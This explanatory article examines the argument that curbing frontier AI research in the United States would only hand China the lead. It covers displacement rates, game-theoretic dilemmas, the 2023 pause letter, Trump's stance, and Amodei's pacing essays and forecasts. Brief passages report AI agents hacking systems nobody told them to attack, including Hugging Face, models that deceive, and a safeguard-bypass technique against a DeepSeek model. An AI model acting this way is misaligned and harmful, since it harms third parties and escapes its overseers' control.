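# The argument that AI research will go ahead in China if it is restrained elsewhere

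## What the argument says and where it comes from

The argument from Chinese competition is a standard objection to proposals for slowing or regulating artificial intelligence (AI) research in the United States and allied countries. Its proponents say that Chinese companies and laboratories will continue their research whatever Americans decide, so holding back would forfeit the American lead, and the economic gains that go with it, without making anyone safer. Technology executives, senators and defence officials have all made the argument, usually in a sentence or two.

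The objection applies to any restraint, meaning a rule, agreement or voluntary decision that slows, limits or stops AI research in one place. The strictest form is a pause, which stops all work on more capable models but leaves existing models in use. Pacing is milder and slows improvement without stopping it.

Both proposals concern the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Frontier research needs a great deal of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models). Training new models competes for chips with inference, which is running a finished model each time somebody asks it a question. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models national competition in AI, divides each country's compute between training and inference. It puts training's recent share of AI data-centre capacity at nearly 70 per cent, with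 inference's share likely to grow over the next five to ten years.

A pause on training leaves existing models in service. An office that drafts its contracts with a chatbot can keep doing so, and the idle training chips can serve more customers. The economic cost of a pause is therefore what later, better models would have added, which is much less than everything AI contributes. But the line between training and running models has blurred, because companies now use finished models to help build the next ones. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new model this way, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

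### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. China will continue its AI research whatever the United States does.
2. China can reach the frontier without American work to build on.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of carrying on.
4. Therefore restraint at home is futile or harmful.

The claim that restraint is futile needs different support from the claim that it is harmful. If Chinese laboratories would carry on and could build dangerous systems on their own, those systems will arrive anyway and restraint achieves little, whichever country one would prefer to lead. To show that restraint does harm, a proponent must also judge a Chinese lead to be the worse of two bad outcomes.

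In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch give reasons for that judgement. They think AI is an indefinite race, which, unlike a marathon, has no finishing line and in which relative position matters at every moment. If China developed economically transformative AI first, they argue, the gap between the two countries' national incomes could widen exponentially, and national income decides long wars. Even a brief Chinese lead might tempt Xi Jinping to move against Taiwan before the chance passed. These claims are in some tension, since a country can recover from a setback in an indefinite race and so ought to be able to recover from a short pause. Prasad and Welch would presumably answer that a war could not be undone. They say their advice holds unless "existential safety concerns" about AI become overwhelming, so someone who thinks those concerns are already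 overwhelming can accept most of their reasoning and still favour restraint.

The premises about China's intentions and abilities get less scrutiny. DMMF, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people take them at face value, and doubted that China would develop human-level AI if Western laboratories stopped. DMMF cited China's trouble with advanced chips, its thin record of cutting-edge research, and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the ruling party. Others in the discussion pointed to China's heavy investment, its large pool of engineers and its aim of global leadership in AI by 2030. One of them asked what time frame DMMF had in mind, since China very likely could not do it within a year but probably could within a century. That seems the right question, because the claim that China can reach the frontier alone means little without a date, and a restraint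 that delayed a dangerous system by ten years would hardly be futile.

The argument also works only against one-sided restraint. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter repeatedly proposes an agreement with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America must not stop alone. The supporter cites Pause AI, an activist group that primarily asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Saying that China will continue does not answer this proposal, because the treaty is meant to make China pause too. The opponent needs a different premise, such as that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and then cheat.

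### Continuing, moving and overtaking

People who say "China will do it anyway" are often making three claims at once. They are claiming that AI research will continue in China even if it is restrained elsewhere, that the restraint will cause research to move to China, and that China will end up ahead. Any of these can be true without the others.

Showing that Chinese research would continue regardless requires evidence that China has its own budgets, plans and chips for AI, and reasons for wanting it that do not depend on what Americans do. Showing that restraint elsewhere moves research to China requires a comparison between what Chinese laboratories did after a restraint and what they would have done without it. Researchers who emigrate to China and investors who redirect their money there would count as evidence. A rise in Chinese output after a new American rule would not be enough,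 since output may have been rising already. Whether China ends up ahead depends on the size of the American lead, the speed of each side and the length of the restraint.

Displacement is the name for research that one country gives up and another carries out because of the restraint. The displacement rate measures it:

$$\text{displacement rate} = \frac{\text{change in research elsewhere caused by the restraint}}{\text{research given up at home}}$$

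Suppose the home country gives up 100 units of research, where a unit might be a million dollars of spending or a fixed amount of training compute. If foreign research rises by 30 units as a result, the displacement rate is 0.3 and the world total falls by 70. If foreign research does not change, the rate is zero and the world total falls by 100. If foreign research drops by 20, the rate is −0.2 and the world total falls by 120. Only a rate above 1 would leave the world with more research than before.

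Taken literally, "China will carry on regardless" implies a rate of zero. If Chinese laboratories do exactly what they would have done anyway, no research has moved there, and the restraint has removed all the research it was meant to remove.

China could still overtake a country that restrains its research, even if none of that research moves to China. In an invented example, the home country does 200 units of research a year, the foreign country does 120, and the home country starts 240 units ahead in accumulated work. The home country then cuts its research by 100 units a year. If foreign research doesn't change, the gap shrinks by 20 units a year and closes after twelve years. If foreign research rises by 30 units to 150 a year, the gap closes in just under five years. If it falls by 20 units to 100 a year, both countries do the same amount and the gap never closes. A country can therefore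 lose its lead even when the displacement rate is low, and the length of the restraint may matter more than the rate.

Climate economists use the same ratio, which they call carbon leakage. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines it as the increase in emissions outside the countries that cut their emissions, divided by the reduction inside them. The panel also warns that this simple indicator misses much of the complexity of what happens abroad, and the warning also applies to AI. The displacement rate measures only the amount of research, not who does it, how carefully, or for what purpose. Thirty units of research in a secretive military laboratory might well be worse than a hundred in a company that lets outsiders test its models.

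A negative rate follows if the follower depends on the leader. Part of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's work through publication, copying or theft. Distillation is the clearest case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", and notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. The method needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones could keep distilling from the last American model until they came close to it, and then they would have nothing left to copy. Research that builds on each new American release would also stop.

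A follower that can no longer copy may instead spend more on original research to make up the loss, so its research could increase even as its progress slows. Any measure of displacement therefore has to track both research and progress.

### Two dilemmas

Foreign research might also fall because a rival is under less pressure to compete. That depends on what each government wants, and two ideas from game theory and international relations describe the possibilities. The table shows the outcomes when each country can either hold back or advance, ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

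| | China holds back | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | Neither gains on the other, and both have time to make AI safer. Second-best for each. | China takes the lead. Worst for the United States, best for China. |
| United States advances | The United States extends its lead. Best for the United States, worst for China. | Neither gains much on the other, and both run higher risks. Third-best for each. |

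In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by advancing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. An American planner prefers to advance in either case, to extend the lead if China holds back and to avoid falling behind if China advances. A Chinese planner reasons the same way, so both countries advance, though both would prefer that neither did.

Game theorists label the payoffs T for advancing alone, R for joint restraint, P for a race and S for holding back alone, and a prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts the model for nuclear arms races but rejects it for AI. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country (*AI as a Trojan horse race*, 2026). If a hastily built system could escape its makers' control, advancing alone might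 be worse than joint restraint (R > T), in which case a country that trusted its rival to hold back would have no reason to race.

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, a rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe, even if neither wants the lead. Prasad and Welch recount the naval race before the First World War, in which Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet and Britain unveiled the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906. Each side's new ships gave the other a reason to build more. They use the race as an example of an indefinite race, but it fits the security dilemma at least as well. In terms of the table, both governments might rank joint restraint highest and still race, because neither can tell whether the other's programme is defensive.

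In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise is useless without inspection and penalties because each side gains by breaking it, whereas credible information about the other side's intentions might be enough to resolve a security dilemma.

### The 2023 letter and the replies

People were arguing about this before the public noticed. Grace made the case for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022. On 10 February 2023, three days after Microsoft launched an AI-powered version of its Bing search engine, a reporter from Vox asked the company's executives in Washington whether the United States should slow down. One of them replied that the first question to ask was "do we believe China will slow down as well?" The executive did not believe for a moment that it would, and compared the situation to the Cold War contest with Russia. Vox published the remark in *The case for slowing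 down AI* (2023), and later commentators took it as a model of the argument.

The argument first reached a wide audience a few weeks later. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which its staff wrote with advice from outside experts. The institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it said explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter.

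Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed a pause because "it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, 7 April 2023), though he also said that people might be understating the dangers of AI. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Mike Rounds saw the greater risk in "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us in this field" (TechTarget, *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.*). Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, told the senators that a verifiable international pause, the kind the letter had proposed, would be "close to impossible" to negotiate, Defense Daily reported. He preferred to delay China through export controls, which are government limits on selling it advanced chips and chip-making tools.

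In May two Pentagon officials made the same argument. John Sherman, the chief information officer, said that adversaries overseas would not stop, and Craig Martell, the chief AI officer, said that "if we stopped for six months, we're going to lose that leadership" (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023)). The Future of Life Institute had already asserted the opposite in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Neither side offered a measurement of China's lag. The institute's answer also covered only a six-month pause, though the same document conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer.

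Other critics disputed the premise that China would press on. On 11 April, Fortune (2023) recalled Schmidt's warning and pointed to new Chinese rules that would require companies to submit generative AI for an official security assessment before releasing it to the public. These rules are weaker evidence than they seem, because they restrict the use of a model, and a laboratory can go on training while it waits for approval. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, which named the objection the "Because China" argument, also cited the rules but conceded that Beijing might want to keep research under central control more than to slow it. The essay also argued that rivalry can be a reason for caution, since America would have lost if hasty deployment threw its society into chaos while China stayed stable.

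The argument returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. His reasons now were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had told it to attack. President Trump rejected a slowdown, citing competition with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made nearly the same argument as Schmidt. By December, AsiaOne reported, Amodei was saying that the United States should not pause unless China did too.

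## The case that restraint would hand China the lead and the gains

President Trump is the argument's most powerful supporter. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In six posts on his social network, Truth Social, the next day, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

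The posts combine two independent arguments. If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down, whatever China does. The argument about China matters for people who suspect that the danger is real, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, addressed them. He accepted that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", but he didn't want them to sacrifice the American lead, and he called losing that lead a national security threat. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they make but also thought staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026) relayed both remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

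David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, attacked the laboratories instead. If Amodei and the other executives wanted to slow down, he wrote, they could stop without new rules or relief from antitrust law. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial, quoted him with approval and added that "global pacing" in cooperation with China would give up the American edge. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the lead over China is small and valuable, a White House adviser should not be inviting the leading laboratories to stop work. Sacks may not have believed that the executives would stop. Or he may expect other American companies to take over the work, in which case a voluntary slowdown by a few laboratories would do little to reduce the country's lead.

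Leavy, who called the slowdown plan a gift to China, thinks a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run it. Amodei's plan asks for inspectors inside laboratories, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models, since users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because one program can fetch the same model many times. But if Leavy is right, the United States could lose influence through restraint even if China never matched the most advanced models.

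### The May 2025 hearing

Democrats once shared much of this outlook. At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025 (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*), Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, said that America had to beat China for both economic and national security. He asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, what would happen if the United States copied Europe and required developers to get approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous", because a model needs compute, algorithms and data, and a rule that cut off any of them would make American products worse than foreign ones, which people would then use instead. Asked how far ahead the United States was, he said "not a huge amount of time".

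Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted the industry to move quickly. She feared "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment spread abroad while the United States lagged behind. She proposed that a government agency adopt technical standards to help the industry move faster. Cruz objected that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. Brian Schatz, another Democrat, wanted some guardrails but said that nobody on his side was proposing approval in advance, and that the point of the race was for American values to prevail. Both parties wanted America to win the race but disagreed about which rules would slow the country down.

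Cruz later proposed a law that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from regulation. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had embraced this light-touch approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025).

By September 2026 the agreement had broken down. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act so that AI development could slow. Altman had changed his mind too, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

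### What a Chinese lead would mean

Trump and Johnson said little about what China would do with a lead. Anthropic gave a detailed answer in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), four months before its chief executive called for pacing.

The military case depends on how quickly AI can be put to use. Strategists in the Chinese army hope AI will help them catch up with and then surpass the American military, and the army already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A new tank takes years to reach the troops, but Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new model capability within weeks. It also expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would produce a lead in other military technologies.

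Cyber operations are the best example of how a lead of only a few months could matter. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities on its own and chain them together. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

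Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to watch and punish other people, which limits how much they can repress, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications, and to China's export of such tools to other autocrats. In remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published in *'We Must Do Both'*, Cruz said that after a Chinese victory "AI will be a tool for global surveillance and control".

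Another gain at stake is control of the rules and technical standards that other countries adopt. At the 2025 hearing Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, noted that 78 per cent of the world's people live outside both the United States and China. He thought the country whose technology they adopted would win the race, and that the first supplier would be hard to displace, as Huawei had been in 5G mobile networks. Cantwell wanted five leading democracies to set the rules together and to tell others not to buy technology with a government back door.

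Anthropic also argues that if careful laboratories slow down and careless ones take their place at the frontier, the world may end up less safe, which should carry weight with people who favour restraint. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But the Chinese laboratories had less reason to worry because their models were weaker, and it is uncertain whether they would stay careless at the frontier.

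The company then imagines the world of 2028 twice:

| | American lead is secure | China is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| What policymakers did | Tightened export controls and curbed distillation | Left loopholes open or loosened the controls |
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Use of AI at home | American firms and agencies adopt it widely | China adopts it faster than the United States |
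| Cyber operations | Defenders in democracies gain ground | Chinese operators get into more infrastructure abroad |
| Markets elsewhere | Most countries use American AI | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, above all in poorer countries |

Anthropic wrote these scenarios to support a set of policies, and they don't measure anything. They also support the case against restraint less than they first appear to. The two futures differ in China's access to American chips and models. Nobody slows American research in either one, so anyone who cites the paper against a pause must also claim that a pause would have the same effect as weak export controls. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are still slightly worse than American ones. China does its damage by deploying them faster and selling them more cheaply, and continued American research at the frontier would not prevent that.

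The paper mainly recommends tighter export controls, along with action against distillation and support for American AI exports. Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three. Chinese laboratories are its cheapest competitors, distillation copies its products, and controls on chips raise its rivals' costs. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that it was the fourth most valuable private company in the world (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic has also acted against its commercial interest by refusing to serve any company with a Chinese majority owner. Its interest in these policies is a reason to check the paper's claims against other evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

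Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination. Anthropic would answer that leads compound. A laboratory with more compute runs more experiments, finds better algorithms and builds better models, which then help to design their successors. On this view, a lead of a few months might grow into one that no rival could close. But this process requires compute, which by Anthropic's own account China lacks. Compounding therefore explains how the United States could pull away much better than how China would do so during an American pause.

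### Why the gains are said to make restraint impossible

Trump applies an economic version of the argument to data centres, which he calls the "Golden Goose". He has said that communities that turn them away will end up "backwards and poor" while the rest of the country gets the jobs and investment (*Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026)).

At the 2025 hearing, Cruz said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger. He credited the light regulation of the early internet, and blamed European rules for European firms attracting only 6 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agreed in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025), saying that AI could do for consumers and workers what the internet had done.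 The comparison is weaker than Cruz suggests, because he also attributed the growth gap to shale oil and gas, which technology rules don't explain. Two economies also differ in too many ways over thirty years to isolate the effect of one policy by comparing their sizes.

The reasoning does not depend on Europe, however. Its steps are roughly these:

1. AI raises the output of the firms that use it, so a firm that goes without loses customers to one that doesn't.
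2. Growth brings governments tax revenue and military strength, so a country that abstains falls behind one that continues.
3. The gains come soon and go to the developer and its country, while the whole world shares the risks.
4. Each government therefore does better by continuing, whatever the others do, and none will give the gains up.

AI also brings quick political rewards. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists a booming stock market and a building boom in data centres, chip factories and power plants among the reasons for Trump's enthusiasm. European governments also said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

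A little algebra shows what the third step contributes. Suppose frontier research brings a country a gain of *g* and does expected harm of *h* to the world, and that the country itself suffers a fraction *s* of the harm. A government that cares only about its own people will continue as long as

$$g > s \times h$$

In an invented example, two rival countries can each gain 10 units from a research programme that does 30 units of harm. Each programme does 7.5 units of harm to each of the two, and the rest falls on other countries. If only one country advances, it comes out 2.5 units ahead and its rival loses 7.5. If both advance, each ends up 5 units worse off than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports the conclusion that both will continue.

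If the harm doubles to 60 units and the gain stays the same, a country that advances alone loses 5 units, and each country does better to hold back whatever its rival does. Large gains therefore show that states will continue only if they exceed the harm that a government expects its own research to do to its own people. This is often true of ordinary pollution, because the wind carries most of it elsewhere. But a country that built an AI system nobody could control would suffer along with everyone else. A supporter of the argument could reply that falling behind a hostile power is itself a heavy loss, which the example leaves out, and that governments discount dangers they have never seen. Both replies are reasonable, but they rest on the fear of China and the psychology of governments rather than on productivity.

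The conclusion also assumes, among other things, that a country loses the gains if it gives up the research. Most countries do no frontier research, and their firms still raise output by using models from abroad. A government that expected to buy or copy the results within a year would lose much less than the full gain by holding back. To expect a larger loss, it would have to fear that the leader would refuse to sell or use its head start to dominate whole industries.

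Another condition is that governments and voters pursue the gains, and some already decline them. A poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61 per cent of Americans, and 54 per cent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. Trump's warning to such places makes sense only if they might refuse. Refusing a data centre is a much smaller step than halting a national research programme, since a neighbouring town may accept it and the country loses nothing. But the refusals show that a large economic gain does not settle a political decision by itself.

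If no government could ever give up the gains from AI, the United States would not restrain its research either, and nobody would need to warn against restraint. The people who issue the warning must therefore think that American restraint is possible and Chinese restraint is not. They may be right, but their evidence has to be about China specifically, because the economics of AI are much the same in both countries.

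Firms that ask for restraint raise a similar difficulty. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026)). The question is a fair one for anyone who thinks profit rules out restraint, because Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all just asked to slow down. Sacks argued that giving up some raw power is good business, because AI companies face heavy legal liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer reliable models. If he is right, developers already pay for part of the risk they create, and the third step above is too strong. It would also be hard to argue that companies slowing down for these reasons are sacrificing their profits.

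### Selling chips to China

People who warn that safety rules would help China sometimes also favour selling it advanced AI chips. The clearest case is Trump, who announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Six days earlier, Chhabra had urged senators to resist such sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has likewise described the risks of AI as overblown. It seems strange to sell China the input it most lacks if a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe. When Amodei called for pacing, by contrast, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and Beijing dismissed his call as a Cold War script (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

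Defenders of the chip sales reply that they keep China dependent. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The defenders argue that Chinese firms that write their software for American chips have less reason to buy from Huawei, that the revenue pays for American research, and that Washington keeps leverage it could use later. Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, argued at the 2025 hearing that customers in the rest of the world who find American technology hard to get will choose what is available, even if it is worse.

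This reply is more consistent than critics allow. Its supporters think that somebody else will supply whatever America withholds, whether research or chips. The claim about chips can be tested fairly directly, because it requires China to be able to replace the chips it can't buy. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by total processing performance. At that level, Huawei could not fill the gap for years.

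The sales would also have to weaken China's efforts to make its own chips. Chhabra doubts that they would, because China's "dual circulation" strategy aims to free the country from foreign inputs while making other countries rely on Chinese goods. He expects Beijing to buy American chips only until it can do without them. China's big programmes to build a chip industry also began years before the export controls, so the controls did not create its ambition to make its own chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. An executive who wants the chips has a motive to say this, but if the remark is accurate, the sales give China compute now and do very little to make it dependent on American chips.

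The reply also substantially weakens the larger argument that China will reach the frontier whatever Americans do. If China needs American chips so badly that selling them gives Washington leverage over it, then China can't easily reach the frontier alone.

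## The case that the United States can slow down and stay ahead

Some supporters of restraint agree with its critics that China should not lead in AI. They argue that a leading country can give up part of its lead and still stay ahead, and that the time this gives it is best spent on safety.

How long the leader can delay without losing its lead depends on the catch-up time, which is the number of months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. In a hypothetical example, the catch-up time is 12 months and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after 12 months. If the leader continues at half speed, the follower draws level after 24 months, but the leader makes only 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so its total delay is still 12 months. Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the same delay over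 a longer period. A leader that wants more time also has to slow the follower down or persuade it to slow down.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies should slow down, but that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. Shultz (2026) quoted this phrase to criticise it in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

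Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023 because he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. That year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack, and he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can examine the failures directly. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

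His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. The first is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Without them, nobody outside a company could confirm that it had slowed down. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

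Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power behind it. That was a fair criticism of a voluntary scheme. In November Amodei proposed making the access compulsory and letting the government block a model's training or release, which would meet the objection if Congress agreed.

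The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Coordination matters because one laboratory can do little alone. Amodei's company had said earlier that a pause by a single laboratory would change which laboratory was ahead without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

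In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while recognising how hard it is to check compliance. The United States would meanwhile keep its export controls. Stan reported that Amodei wanted the country to refuse to sell chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation and better security at American laboratories. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

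The plan depends on the controls. Amodei hoped for a year or two, but he later said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The existing lead would therefore cover only the lower end of what he wanted, and only if the country used nearly all of it. The rest would have to come from slowing China or reaching an agreement with it. In effect, Amodei was proposing to give up some of the commanding lead that Anthropic had described in its May paper.

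### The November sequel and what Anthropic did

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These are all reasons to think a pause undesirable, but they don't show that the American government would be unable to impose one.

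Amodei also outlined a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators get access by right.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
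5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. His brief answer on China, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarised it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also endorsed three bills on chips.

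Anthropic had meanwhile delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights (its trained parameters), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new model that "advances the frontier" for capabilities research (work to make later models more capable). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also paused some launches. Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks during the summer after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

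Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore a commercial sacrifice, but it mostly helps OpenAI and Google. The American lead over China shrinks only if the other American laboratories slow down too.

In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the reader Archimedes doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would surely expose such a public deception. Young may be right, but the exchange illustrates why Amodei put evaluators first, since an outsider can't distinguish a deliberate delay from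 an ordinary gap between training runs.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated the effect of each measure with a computer model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure slightly too low. The waiting periods do more:

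| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay slows Anthropic only a little because its other research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments and begin the postponed run in January with better methods, which recovers most of the lost time. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every new model, so its delays accumulate over the generations. Each model starts helping to build its successor two weeks late, which makes the successor arrive later too.

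Lifland stressed that these projections are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, 5 months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

The effect of a delay also depends on how Anthropic uses the time. If the company uses the six weeks to finish protecting its model weights, it might prevent a theft that would have wiped out the country's whole lead. A forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive doesn't measure that benefit.

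### Four ways to slow American laboratories

The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which preceded both of Amodei's essays, describes four ways the federal government could slow frontier research. It recommends starting with the simplest and moving towards the more demanding ones.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would order companies to stop improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce the order by requiring them to use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which would leave none for training. Companies might prepare by stockpiling training data, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. The group treats the pause as a stopgap, but it thinks the government could impose one with almost no preparation. This contradicts Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible.

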